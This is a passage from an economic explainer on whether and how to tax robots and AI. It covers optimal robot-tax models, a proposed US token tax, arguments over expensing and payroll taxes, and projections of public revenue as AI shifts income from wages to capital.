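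### Redistributing through wages

Governments that already redistribute through income tax might still need a robot tax because the tax authority can observe people's incomes but not their hourly wages. Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and makes $40,000 by working 2,000 hours a year. A more skilled worker who earns $50 an hour can make the same amount in 800 hours. If the government gives generous support to everyone with an income of $40,000, some skilled workers will cut their hours to qualify, which limits how generous the support can be.

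A robot tax changes wages before income tax applies. If robots replace routine workers and make skilled workers more productive, a tax that reduces the number of robots might raise the routine worker's hourly wage to $21 and lower the skilled worker's to $49. The routine worker now earns $42,000, and the skilled worker needs 857 hours to match that instead of 800. This makes cutting hours less attractive to the skilled worker, so the government can redistribute more.

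In the theorem, the government doesn't need this indirect method because it can tax each kind of labor at its own rate. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, drop that assumption and require everyone with the same income to pay the same income tax. They then derive a formula for the best robot tax. In slightly simplified form, it is a sum over groups of workers from the lowest paid to the highest:

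t = Σ m × (x / R) × e / (1 + e) × g

- m, the group's marginal income tax rate
- x / R, the group's total earnings divided by total spending on robots
- e, how strongly people's working hours respond to pay (0.5 in the main estimate)
- g, the percentage by which the wage gap between neighboring groups widens when the number of robots rises by 1%

The sum measures how much more income tax the government could collect, without making anyone worse off, if there were slightly fewer robots and smaller wage gaps. Costinot and Werning take the effect on wages from research by Acemoglu and Restrepo on industrial robots in US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. The effect is tiny, with g averaging about 0.005, but it can still justify a noticeable tax on each robot because total US earnings were 245 times spending on robots.

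The main estimate is a tax of 4.28% of a robot's price, and other assumptions give 3.78% to 6.42%. Accounts of this research often give a lower range. For example, Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports 1% to 3.7%, which matches the 2018 draft. Both ranges are far below what many supporters of a robot tax want, and Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

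A 4.28% robot tax would not fully offset the 7.65% payroll tax on US employers if employers bear the payroll tax themselves. But if wages have fallen to absorb the payroll tax, the robot tax would favor workers over robots.

Only changes in wage gaps matter in the formula. If robots reduced everyone's pay by the same percentage, the best robot tax would be zero. If a technology narrowed the gaps by reducing the pay of skilled workers most, the formula would produce a subsidy. This makes it hard to use the argument to support a tax on AI, because AI that writes, translates or programs competes with many well-paid people. The 1990–2007 data on factory robots can't show how AI will affect wage gaps.

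Costinot and Werning also find, in a simple version of their model, that the best tax falls as machines improve. Inequality rises, but each additional machine does less to widen wage gaps. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, better AI raises the best tax because it gives firms a stronger reason to automate at their rivals' expense.

A government that could not change its income tax might want a much larger machine tax. In Costinot and Werning's simulations, the best rate then ranges from a subsidy of 11% to a tax of 126%, depending on how much the government cares about poorer people. But reforming the income tax itself would do far more good.

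### A tax for one generation of workers

The third argument, which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles make in VoxEU, is that automation may now move too fast for older workers to keep their jobs while their children train for different ones. Many earlier changes in the economy were slow enough to allow this. Their model, in Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, drops the same assumption as Costinot and Werning's, so the government can't tax routine and nonroutine workers differently when they earn the same income. It also assumes that workers choose an occupation only once, when they are young.

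People in the model decide before they start work whether to acquire nonroutine skills, which are harder for some to learn than for others. They can't change occupation later. Robots replace routine workers and complement nonroutine ones, and robots get cheaper over time. The generations already working when robots become cheap therefore have to stay in occupations they chose when robots were more expensive.

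A robot tax raises routine wages relative to nonroutine ones. Among older workers, this redistributes income usefully without distorting their choice of occupation, which they have already made. But it also discourages young people from acquiring nonroutine skills just as the economy needs more people to have them. The government in the model therefore taxes robots only while the older generations are still working. In the December 2020 revision, the best rate is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the decade from 2028, 0.6% in the decade from 2038 and zero after that.

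This result depends on governments keeping a promise to end the tax, which they would find hard to do. In 2048, there will again be routine workers who can't retrain, and a government that wants to help them will be tempted to extend the tax. If young people expect an extension, fewer of them will acquire nonroutine skills. The model also assumes that young people know which skills will remain valuable. If AI takes over nonroutine work too, they may have no safe occupation to train for, which would weaken the reason for ending the tax.

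Rebelo and colleagues distinguish their argument from Gates's, which is that a robot tax should replace lost tax revenue. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The most detailed US proposal for a token tax is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 6 August 2026 with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It would tax companies that develop large AI models, modify them or sell access to them.

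According to PRIA's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would owe the larger of two amounts. One is 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes. The other is 3% of what it charges for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. The token calculation matters mainly for companies that give AI away or bundle it with other products. If a company processed tokens worth $10 million but charged only $5 million for AI, it would owe $200,000 based on the tokens, because the revenue calculation would produce only $150,000.

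Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise as unemployment goes above that. The measure is U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none. The revenue would pay for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which would give grants to create jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses of AI.

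In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a release from Casar's office, the sponsors say the tax would also save jobs by helping to cancel the tax break for automation. At the starting rates, it would save few jobs. Suppose an AI service costs $51,750 a year, the same as the machine in the earlier example, and the provider passes on the whole 3% tax. The service then costs about $53,300, still less than the worker's $53,825. The rate would have to exceed 4% to change the firm's choice. Many AI services cost far less than a worker, and a 3% tax adds only $300 to a $10,000 subscription.

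The bill would do more to raise money for new jobs than to protect existing ones. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports it, argues that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses prove wrong. But revenue depends on AI sales, which could be large even if AI mostly helped workers. The unemployment trigger has a similar weakness, because unemployment also rises in recessions unrelated to AI.

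The House referred the bill to two committees, and in late August PRIA listed no votes on it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but a similar tax could return in a later budget. Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Congress can pass tax measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

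### Problems of design

In the models above, the government can tax machines that replace workers and leave the rest alone. A token tax can't do this because, as Brollo and colleagues noted, the same AI system may replace workers at one firm and help them at another. Critics of a compute tax call it too blunt, and PYMNTS lists the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo among those with doubts. The redistributive argument is especially vulnerable because, if AI helps low-paid workers do better-paid tasks, taxing it could widen the wage gaps the tax is meant to narrow.

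One reply is to tax layoffs instead of machines. Beraja and Zorzi suggest that a government could require firms that automate to pay severance to displaced workers, or charge higher payroll taxes to firms that lay off more people. A charge on all layoffs would not require defining a robot or a token. US unemployment insurance already works partly this way, but Guo's evidence, described earlier, suggests a drawback, since firms facing higher unemployment taxes hired fewer people. A charge on layoffs also misses firms that automate by not replacing workers who leave.

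Measuring AI use is also difficult. Utilities already meter the electricity that data centers use, but Faivre and Cen point out that much computing is hard to classify. A search engine, for example, may produce data that later trains an AI model. Taxing sales of AI services avoids some of this difficulty, but a firm can avoid buying a service by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to run. The bill would tax a firm that runs such a model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials would then have to decide why the firm's workforce costs fell, which a token tax was supposed to make unnecessary.

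A tax on data centers carries the greatest risk of moving computing abroad. A tax on customers' use is harder to escape, because it applies wherever the servers are. Governments would still have to collect it from foreign providers, and a multinational firm could buy AI through a subsidiary in another country.

Another objection is that taxing automation would reduce productivity. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Gates's proposed tax even though he is "perfectly fine" with higher taxes on the very rich, Fortune (2026) reported. The rates recommended in the models already allow for lost output, which is one reason they are low. But the estimated gains are also small. Beraja and Zorzi's figure of 0.20% assumes that the tax falls on the right machines and ends on time, so a tax that also fell on AI that helps workers could easily do more harm than good.

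## The case that tax codes do not favor machines over workers

Gates and many other supporters of a tax on automation believe that existing taxes push firms toward machines. Michel (2026), who works on tax policy at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that they do not. He also doubts that capital has been gaining at workers' expense, because the labor share of US income after taxes and depreciation is close to its long-run average of 69%. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favors low rates and broad tax bases, takes a similar position. Its analyst Muresianu writes in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* that "the tax code does not advantage automation". Their arguments vary in strength, and two of them partly weaken each other.

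### The same deduction for machines and wages

Acemoglu and colleagues want smaller depreciation allowances because they think the current ones give firms an artificial incentive to automate. Michel replies that expensing "is not a subsidy; it is equal treatment," because firms already deduct wages in the year they pay them and expensing applies the same rule to machines.

To illustrate his point, suppose a firm buys a machine for $100 this year that brings in $110 next year and then wears out. Investors require a 10% return, so the machine is only just worth buying before tax. The profit tax is 21%.

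Under expensing, the firm deducts $100 this year and saves $21 in tax. Next year it pays 21% of $110, or $23.10. At a 10% return, that payment is worth $21 today, so it only repays the government for the deduction. The firm puts up $79 of its own money and ends up with $86.90, a return of 10%.

If the firm instead pays a worker $100 this year for work that brings in $110 next year, the deduction, the later tax and the return are the same. But if the firm had to wait until next year to deduct the price of the machine, it would pay $2.10 in tax on its $10 profit and earn only 7.9%, so it would hire the worker rather than buy the machine.

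Delaying deductions costs a business more when the asset lasts longer or inflation is higher. Michel (2023), in *Expensing and the Taxation of Capital Investment*, calculates that at 2% inflation, the deductions for an asset in the seven-year class are worth 90 cents per dollar spent, while those for an office building are worth only 45 cents. At 5% inflation, the building's deductions are worth 32 cents.

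Muresianu adds, correctly, that the code still penalizes most long-lived assets. But this matters little for automation, which relies mainly on software and equipment that US firms can now deduct immediately. Slow deductions for office buildings do not make it more expensive to replace a clerk with software. They may even discourage hiring, since clerks need office space.

Expensing lets a firm deduct a machine's whole price at once, while it deducts wages year by year. This does not favor machines if the firm can expense other investments too. The legal scholars Abbott and Bogenschneider illustrated the apparent advantage by comparing a $100,000 robot that lasts seven years with a worker who earns $100,000 over the same period. Hemel, in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, points out that the worker is cheaper to begin with, because at 10% interest those wages are worth only about $69,500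 today. If the robot also cost $69,500, the firm could buy it, or put the money into another investment and draw on that to pay the worker. Either way, it could deduct $69,500 this year, so it would choose the robot only if the robot were cheaper before tax. If Congress allowed expensing only for robots, robots would have an advantage.

### Profits above the required return

Under expensing, the firm still pays tax on economic rent. If the $100 machine brings in $130 instead of $110, the firm pays $4.20 more in tax next year, which is 21% of the extra $20.

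Michel and Muresianu conclude that the corporate tax already applies to any exceptional profits from AI. Watson argues in another Tax Foundation article, *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, that governments should focus on taxing these profits and leave the ordinary return on investment untaxed. Bunn and Muresianu (2026) add in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that investors may owe capital gains tax when they sell AI shares, and that data centers pay property tax. In 2025, this property tax revenue helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower its residents' tax burden.

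So far, however, corporate tax payments are falling steeply while profits soar, largely because of write-offs for AI spending, Faler (2026) reports in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*. Part of the fall is tax postponed, which a company can keep doing as long as its investment grows fast enough. The firm in the example owes $23.10 next year, but if it buys another machine for $120 that year, the new deduction saves it $25.20 and it owes nothing on the first machine's earnings.

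Zwick (2020), in *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, raises the same issue about the low capital tax rate that Acemoglu and colleagues measured. Expensing lets firms take deductions earlier but doesn't make them larger, so a rate calculated from tax receipts during an investment boom can look too low. But Zwick agrees that the tax burden on capital has fallen over time. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, are less confident than Michel about taxing windfall profits, which they say is hard under the current system.

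### Machines bought with borrowed money

The two-period example assumes that the firm uses its shareholders' money. Fichtner and Michel state the same assumption in *Options for Corporate Capital Cost Recovery*, where they write that expensing produces a zero effective tax rate on "equity-financed capital".

If the firm borrows the money instead, the interest deduction turns expensing into a subsidy, as in the earlier example. On a $79 loan at 10% interest, the deduction saves the firm $1.66. The firm would then come out slightly ahead even if the machine brought in only $108, a return below the loan's interest rate.

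Batchelder (2026), in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, accepts that expensing on its own would treat machines and wages alike within the firm. She objects to the rest of the tax system, including the interest deduction, and says almost all tax experts agree that this deduction should never accompany expensing. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* describes the tax treatment of debt as a subsidy for companies that borrow to build AI data centers.

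The subsidy disappears if the lender pays as much tax on the interest as the firm saves. Some lenders pay more, since the top federal rate on interest income is 40.8%. But Hemel notes that foreigners and tax-favored investors hold much of US corporate debt and often pay no tax on the interest. Michel's 2026 article does not discuss interest. A supporter of expensing could meet the objection by giving up the interest deduction. Occhino (2025), in *Investment Expensing Without Tax Credits or Interest Deductibility*, finds that expensing without the deduction or investment tax credits would equalize marginal effective tax rates across assets and between debt and equity financing.

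### Two layers of tax on profit

Michel's best-known argument is that the government taxes corporate profit twice. A company that earns $100 pays $21 in corporate tax. If it distributes the remaining $79, a shareholder in the top bracket pays 23.8% of that, or $18.80. The total is $39.80, almost the same as the $40.80 owed on $100 of wages at the top federal rate.

Many shareholders never pay the second tax. Batchelder writes that individuals pay tax on less than 30% of corporate income, partly because retirement accounts and foreign investors own so much stock. If the top rate applied to 30% of the $79, the second tax would raise $5.64 and the total would be $26.64. Hemel notes that shareholders can also avoid tax on a rising share price by keeping their shares until they die, because their heirs can then sell without paying tax on the earlier gain.

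The double-taxation argument also conflicts with the argument about expensing. When a firm can expense a machine that is only just worth buying, it pays no net corporate tax on that machine. In the two-period example, a top-rate shareholder who provided the $79 would pay 23.8% of the $7.90 gain, or $1.88, and the return would not be taxed further. The combined rate of about 40% applies only to economic rents, which do not determine whether a firm buys one more machine.

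The shareholder tax can still affect automation by raising the return that investors demand, but this argument depends heavily on who owns the firm. In the earlier comparison between a $50,000 worker and a $225,000 machine, investors required 8%. If they all paid the 23.8% tax and still required 8% after it, the machine would have to return 10.5%. It would then cost about $57,400 a year even with expensing, and the firm would keep the worker, who costs $53,825 with payroll tax. If only 30% of investors paid the tax and the required return rose in proportion, the machine would cost about $53,100 a year and the firm would buy it.

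### Taxing the return to saving

Michel calls comparisons of tax rates on labor and capital "somewhat incoherent" because he sees a tax on the ordinary return to saving as a second tax on wages.

Hemel illustrates the idea with two people who each earn $10 and pay 40% tax. Bart spends his remaining $6 at once. Lisa invests hers at 10% and has $6.60 a year later. If the government also takes 40% of her $0.60 return, she has $6.36. She earned the same wage as Bart but pays more tax because she waited to spend it. Halving the tax on her return would leave her with $6.48, still less than the $6.60 she would have if the government taxed only wages.

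According to Hemel, whether the lower rate favors capital depends on what one considers the right tax. The rate favors Lisa compared with a full income tax and penalizes her compared with a tax on consumption. The US system mixes the two, so people can describe it as biased in either direction. Hemel sees some good arguments for taxing capital income, for example because some people inherit much more than others.

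Not all capital income comes from saved wages, though. Hemel argues that most of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's fortune is really pay for his work, which the government will tax as a capital gain, if at all. Batchelder adds that capital income makes up two-thirds of income for the top 0.1% of Americans but only 6% for the bottom 80%, so exempting the ordinary return would mostly benefit the rich.

The argument also concerns neutrality between spending now and spending later, which a tax achieves by exempting the ordinary return. Such a tax can still favor machines over workers if employers bear part of the tax on wages.

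### The labor that goes into machines

People design and build robots, though economists usually count robots as capital. Hemel therefore describes automation as the replacement of some workers by others. In his hypothetical example, a bar replaces its bartenders with robots. Much of the robots' price pays for the work of engineers, who often face higher income tax rates than bartenders.

This changes the conclusion of the worked example. Suppose labor accounts for 60% of the machine's $225,000 price, and the manufacturer bears the 7.65% payroll tax on that labor. The price then includes about $9,600 of payroll tax, which adds roughly $2,200 to the machine's yearly cost. Without any taxes, the machine would cost about $49,500 a year and the worker $50,000, so the firm would still automate. Taxes add more to the cost of the worker ($3,825) than to the cost of the machine, but they no longer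 change the firm's choice.

The effect is weaker for many AI products. The ceiling on Social Security tax makes payroll tax a smaller share of a highly paid engineer's salary. US payroll tax does not apply to the wages of foreign workers who make chips or robots abroad. And if an AI company charges far more than its costs, much of the price is profit rather than wages.

### Payroll taxes that buy benefits

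Michel accepts that the employer's payroll tax is the only significant difference left between workers and machines in a firm's decision, but he thinks it has little effect because workers bear the tax through lower pay. Hemel calls this the standard view and says people who disagree have to explain why it is wrong.

Workers are more likely to bear a payroll tax that entitles them to benefits, and Hemel points out that Social Security tax is partly a pension contribution. Suppose the worker in the example values the employer's 6.2% Social Security contribution as much as cash, but not the 1.45% for Medicare, whose benefits do not rise with earnings. The worker would then accept a salary of about $47,100 and cost the employer about $50,700. The expensed machine costs $51,750, so the firm would hire the worker.

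Not every worker will value a distant pension so highly, and Guo found that some employers hire less when their unemployment taxes rise. Taxes on shareholders do not necessarily make up for this. A firm decides whether to hire based on its own costs. The tax its owners later pay on dividends matters only if it raises the return they require, which it does not do when untaxed investors provide the money.

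### What Michel and the Tax Foundation would do

Michel would keep expensing and extend it to more buildings, or let firms adjust their later deductions for inflation. The Tax Foundation argues that expensing encourages investment more effectively than a lower corporate tax rate, because part of a rate cut goes to investments firms have already made.

Neither Michel nor the Tax Foundation wants a special tax on AI. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) also opposes one, and recommends training and better unemployment insurance instead. Bunn and Muresiano also oppose special tax breaks for data centers. Michel's *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (2026) defends generally available breaks, such as sales tax exemptions for business inputs, arguing that they make the tax base more neutral.

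The Tax Foundation wants to change the tax treatment of worker training. On a Tax Foundation podcast, Muresianu says a firm can deduct up to about $5,250 for training related to a worker's current role, but nothing for retraining the worker for a new one. If so, a firm saves $2,100 in tax when it spends $10,000 on software, but nothing when it spends the same amount on retraining a worker whose job the software replaced. This is a tax advantage for machines, although Muresianu does not describe it as one.

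He explains that the restriction exists because training can be a form of pay, and a full deduction could leave some pay untaxed for both the firm and the worker. He would allow a larger deduction but keep a limit, while Watson would let firms deduct every kind of training.

Muresianu would also weaken the link between a firm's layoffs and its unemployment tax rate, because he thinks the link makes employers reluctant to hire people who are changing careers. Weakening it would make hiring less risky, but it would also make it cheaper for a firm to lay off workers whose jobs it automates.

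## The case for changing the tax base instead of targeting automation

Much of the dispute between Gates and Michel is about whether taxes push firms toward machines. Other economists worry more about how governments will raise revenue. Taxes on work supply most government revenue in rich countries, so if AI moves income from wages to profits, governments could run short even if taxes never led any firm to automate. These economists would mostly change what governments tax and leave automation alone. They disagree about whether to tax income from capital more heavily or to tax what people spend.

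### A neutral tax system can still lose revenue

In one version of the earlier example, wages had fallen enough to absorb the employer's payroll tax. The worker earned $46,447 and cost the firm $50,000, while the machine, which the firm could expense, cost $51,750 a year. Taxes favored neither. Now suppose better technology cuts the machine's annual cost to $45,000. The firm automates, as it would without taxes.

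The government loses about $7,100 a year in payroll tax, counting both the employer's and the worker's shares, plus the worker's income tax. Under expensing, it collects profit tax only on the firm's $5,000 saving, which comes to $1,050. If the worker finds another job at the same pay, the government ends up $1,050 ahead. If the worker stays unemployed, it ends up roughly $6,000 behind, not counting lost income tax and unemployment benefits.

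A large enough tax on the machine would prevent the loss of tax revenue by keeping the worker in a job that the machine could do more cheaply. Neutrality toward automation and stable revenue are therefore separate aims, and a government that wants both has to raise the money through taxes that don't affect the firm's choice between the worker and the machine.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Suppose national income is $100. Workers receive $60 and pay 25% of it in tax, and owners of capital receive $40 and pay 15%, so the government collects $21. If $10 moves from wages to profits, the government collects $20, and the economy has to grow by 5% to bring revenue back to $21. If the $10 goes instead to a foreign AI company that the government can't tax, revenue drops to $18.50, and the economy has to grow by about 13.5% to make up the loss.

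ITIF thinks ordinary growth will be enough to keep federal revenue from falling. According to ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the US labor share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year before revenue fell below its starting level of $4.7 trillion. For revenue to stay below that level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%. Over the past 73 years, it has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year.

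The threshold is this high because ITIF compares each year's revenue with the first year's in dollars. Prices, pensions and public salaries also rise, so a government whose revenue stayed flat for a decade would have to cut services. At ITIF's 17% tax rate on labor, a five-percentage-point fall in the labor share would reduce revenue by 0.85% of GDP, or about a twentieth of federal revenue, compared with what the government would otherwise have collected that year. This estimate is probably too high because ITIF's calculation leaves out the tax on income that moves to capital.

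### Projections that disagree about the direction

Several groups have projected what AI would do to public finances under current tax rules. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, examines cases in which AI displaces a tenth of US workers or all of them. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) builds four scenarios on official US budget projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale estimated revenue in 2030 (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). The table also includes a simulation that Adrian Brown of the Windfall Trust presented in Bangkok.

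| Projection | What AI does | Effect on public finances |
|---|---|---|
| Yale, slow growth | Raises GDP growth slightly | Little change in revenue in 2030 |
| Yale, rapid growth | Raises GDP growth to 3.3% a year; labor share falls | Revenue up to $216 billion higher in 2030 |
| Dynan and colleagues, scenario 1 | Adds 0.5 points to yearly productivity growth; all incomes gain in proportion | Debt lower by 39% of GDP after 30 years |
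| Scenario 2 | Same growth; all gains go to the richest fifth | Debt lower by 49% of GDP |
| Scenario 3 | As in scenario 2, with 2% fewer people in work | Debt lower by 49% of GDP |
| Scenario 4 | Adds 1 point to productivity growth; 6% fewer people in work; all gains go to capital owners in the richest fifth | Debt lower by 49% of GDP |
| RAND | Displaces 10% or 100% of workers | Revenue falls, and tax on higher profits does not make up the loss |
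| Windfall Trust | Displaces 30% of workers over ten years | Revenue 3 to 4% lower, or about 8% lower if profits move abroad |

Growth explains part of the disagreement. The Yale team and Dynan and colleagues assume that AI makes the economy larger, and in the rapid-growth case the extra income more than offsets the lower tax rate on it. The lower rate still reduces the revenue gain. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* quotes Iselin and Nunn's estimate that the gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. Even the full $216 billion is about a tenth of the deficit that the Congressional Budget Office expects for 2030.

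Dynan and colleagues also assume that lost jobs don't reduce output. In their third scenario, other people's work makes up for the missing labor, and in their fourth, machines make up for it. Price and Suresh instead expect displaced workers to spend less, which hurts businesses and reduces revenue further. They compare the shock to a recession even if the workers find new jobs with similar pay.

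Price and Suresh define four scenarios by whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or only what AI costs to run. The price affects tax revenue. Suppose an AI system that costs $10,000 a year to run replaces a $50,000 worker. A monopolist can charge nearly $50,000 for it, and the 21% corporate tax takes about $8,400 of the $40,000 profit. If competition among AI companies forces the price down to $10,000, that profit disappears. The firms that use the AI also compete with each other, so they pass the saving on to their customers, and the government collects tax on neither the wage nor a profit.

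Price and Suresh estimate that in the monopoly case, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If AI is cheap, they warn, falling prices could shrink tax revenue in dollars even if the economy produced as much as before. The government would then pay less for many of the things it buys but owe the same amount on its existing debt.

The revenue loss also depends on whose jobs disappear. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, estimates that taxes on labor provide about two-thirds of federal revenue, and expects AI to displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would lose the most. They pay far more tax than the average worker, so the projected revenue loss is much larger than it would be if AI mainly displaced cashiers.

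Lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 points of the 39-point improvement in debt in the first scenario of Dynan and colleagues, and higher revenue for only 2, so the debt results are not revenue forecasts. Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices rather than with the economy, and the projections assume that many other programs also grow more slowly than GDP. Congress has not usually let programs fall behind in this way. Dynan and colleagues note that several large categories of spending have kept pace with GDP for decades, so part of the improvement may never happen.

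Their fourth scenario comes closest to what people fear will happen to the tax base. They estimate that the government would collect about 15% of the new capital income, compared with the 25.9% average federal tax rate on the richest fifth of households. To get the 15% figure, they average a rate of about 10% on new investments that just break even and 28% on existing assets and economic rents. This gives 19%, from which they subtract 4 points for evasion. GDP ends up 35% larger, but at these rates revenue would grow by only about a quarter, so it would fall as a share of GDP.

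Dynan and colleagues assume government policy does not change. Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab told Fortune (2026) that policymakers must also count the cost of supporting displaced workers, which could use up any extra revenue.

### Taxing capital income more effectively

Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center in August, argue that a special tax on AI can't meet both of its supporters' goals, which are to slow AI down and to raise money. Slowing AI leaves less of it to tax, so a tax that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI much. Gordon and Patel would instead tax capital income as a whole, because much of the gain from AI is likely to end up there. Their options include higher rates on corporate profits and capital gains, an end to the rule that lets heirs escape tax on gains from before they inherited, and a tax on wealth. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy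 (ITEP 2026) takes a similar position, endorsing no single AI tax and listing stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations among the options for Congress.

Their best evidence is an alternative version of the fourth scenario. Dynan and colleagues calculate that if the government taxed the gains at the average rate of 25.9% instead of 15%, debt after 30 years would be lower by 94% of GDP instead of 49%, and below today's level. Gordon and Patel also write that debt falls most when income shifts from labor to capital. That is misleading, because the fourth scenario matches the second scenario's 49-point reduction only because it has twice the growth.

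Taxes on capital differ in how they affect automation. If firms can expense their machines, a higher corporate rate raises more revenue from economic rents without changing a machine's yearly cost. But if a firm borrows to buy the machine, a higher rate makes it slightly cheaper because the interest deduction saves more tax. In the earlier example, the deduction saved the firm about $1,040 a year at a 21% rate and would save about $1,390 at 28%. A higher tax on dividends and capital gains makes machines more expensive if it raises the return that investors require.

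The obvious objection is that capital can move abroad. Dynan and colleagues warn that a country raising its rates alone would collect less revenue and lose more growth than if capital could not leave. ITIF argues that higher taxes would also discourage investment in AI infrastructure and research while China invests heavily in both.

Profits move even more easily than factories. In the Windfall Trust's simulation, profits moving abroad roughly double the loss. Price and Suresh want to stop companies from shifting intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. Taxing shareholders where they live avoids part of the problem, since they owe the tax wherever the company books its profit. But it misses foreign shareholders, who own a large part of US corporate stock.

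### Taxing consumption while people still consume most output

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also want to tax economic rents, but they would avoid taxing the ordinary return on capital for as long as possible. They divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more of people's work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems also absorb a growing share of output for their own purposes.

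They begin with the most that a tax on labor could ever raise. A higher rate takes more of each dollar of wages, but it also leads people to work less. In their model, the maximum as a share of output is:

s / (1 + e × s)

- s, the labor share
- e, how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay

With e at 0.5, the government can raise at most 46% of output from labor taxes when the labor share is 60%, and at most 18% when it is 20%. All levels of US government together collect about 25% of GDP. If the labor share fell below about 29%, labor taxes could not raise that much at any rate. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that labor taxes might still bring in more dollars than today if AI made the economy large enough.

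A consumption tax also reaches people who live on their wealth. Suppose it adds 25% to every price. Someone with $100 of wages can then buy $80 worth of goods, the same as under a 20% tax on wages. Someone with $100 of savings can also buy only $80 worth. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth.

A consumption tax leaves the reward for saving intact, like the tax on wages alone in Hemel's example of Bart and Lisa. Korinek and Lockwood show that, in their model, a government can always replace a tax on the ordinary return with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. They assume that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes. Neither assumption holds for the displaced workers in Beraja and Zorzi's model, so the result has little bearing on the period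 when AI is pushing people out of their jobs.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI that people buy for themselves and exempt AI that firms use in production. A family would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, but a law firm using the same chatbot would not. Governments with a value-added tax can already do this, because businesses can reclaim the tax on what they buy. A compute tax or a robot tax fails the test in the first stage because it falls on capital used in production.

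A consumption tax stays out of the firm's accounts, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of taxes on the choice between a worker and a machine. Workers who pay 25% more for everything may demand higher wages, as they might under an income tax. Replacing a payroll tax with a consumption tax makes hiring cheaper partly because people who live on their wealth then pay some of the tax.

US governments would need a tax of about 37.5% to raise all of their revenue from consumption, which is about two-thirds of income. At such a high rate, people have more reason to buy on the black market or do things themselves. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of washing dishes by hand instead of buying a taxed dishwasher. They would adjust the rates on particular goods to limit this, and tax land, broadcast spectrum and other things whose supply is fixed. They also accept a modest tax on the ordinary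 return to capital if evasion keeps the consumption tax too low and wealth is very unequal. Their disagreement with Gordon and Patel is therefore partly about the order in which to use the same taxes.

### The burden on poorer households

Poorer people pay a larger share of their income in consumption taxes because they save less of it. Suppose the tax again adds 25% to prices. A household that earns $40,000 and spends it all pays $8,000 in tax, or 20% of its income. A household that earns $400,000 and spends half of it pays $40,000, or 10%.

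Korinek and Lockwood reply in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that the tax and benefit system as a whole can still favor the poor. A government could tax each household's income minus its net saving, with higher rates for those who spend more. It could also pay part of the revenue back to households. If every household received $10,000 a year, the poorer household could buy as much as it could without the tax. The richer household, if it saved the same amount as before, would still pay $32,000 more than it received.

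A later government could cut the payments but keep the tax. Introducing the tax would also hurt retirees, who may have already paid income tax on their savings and would pay again when they spend them. Very rich people who never spend most of their wealth can postpone the tax for decades. Dynan and colleagues see one practical advantage in this delay. If a government acts only after AI has produced enormous returns, it can still tax most of that money because the owners will not have spent it yet. They suggest exempting moderate amounts of consumption.

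### Taxing AI systems that keep what they produce

The second stage would come if AI companies largely ran themselves and reinvested nearly everything in data centers and power plants, leaving few wages and little consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the capital of the AI systems directly, including its ordinary return.

They compare the decision to harvesting. Whatever the government takes this year pays for consumption now, but it can no longer grow and yield revenue later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%, regardless of how productive the AI is. If AI capital worth $1,000 billion grew by 20% before tax, the government would take $48 billion of the resulting $1,200 billion. The remaining $1,152 billion would be 15% more than the year before, so next year's revenue would also be 15%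 higher. The 4% depends on an assumption about how much people value extra consumption as they get richer. With another standard assumption and the same growth, the best rate is about 11%.

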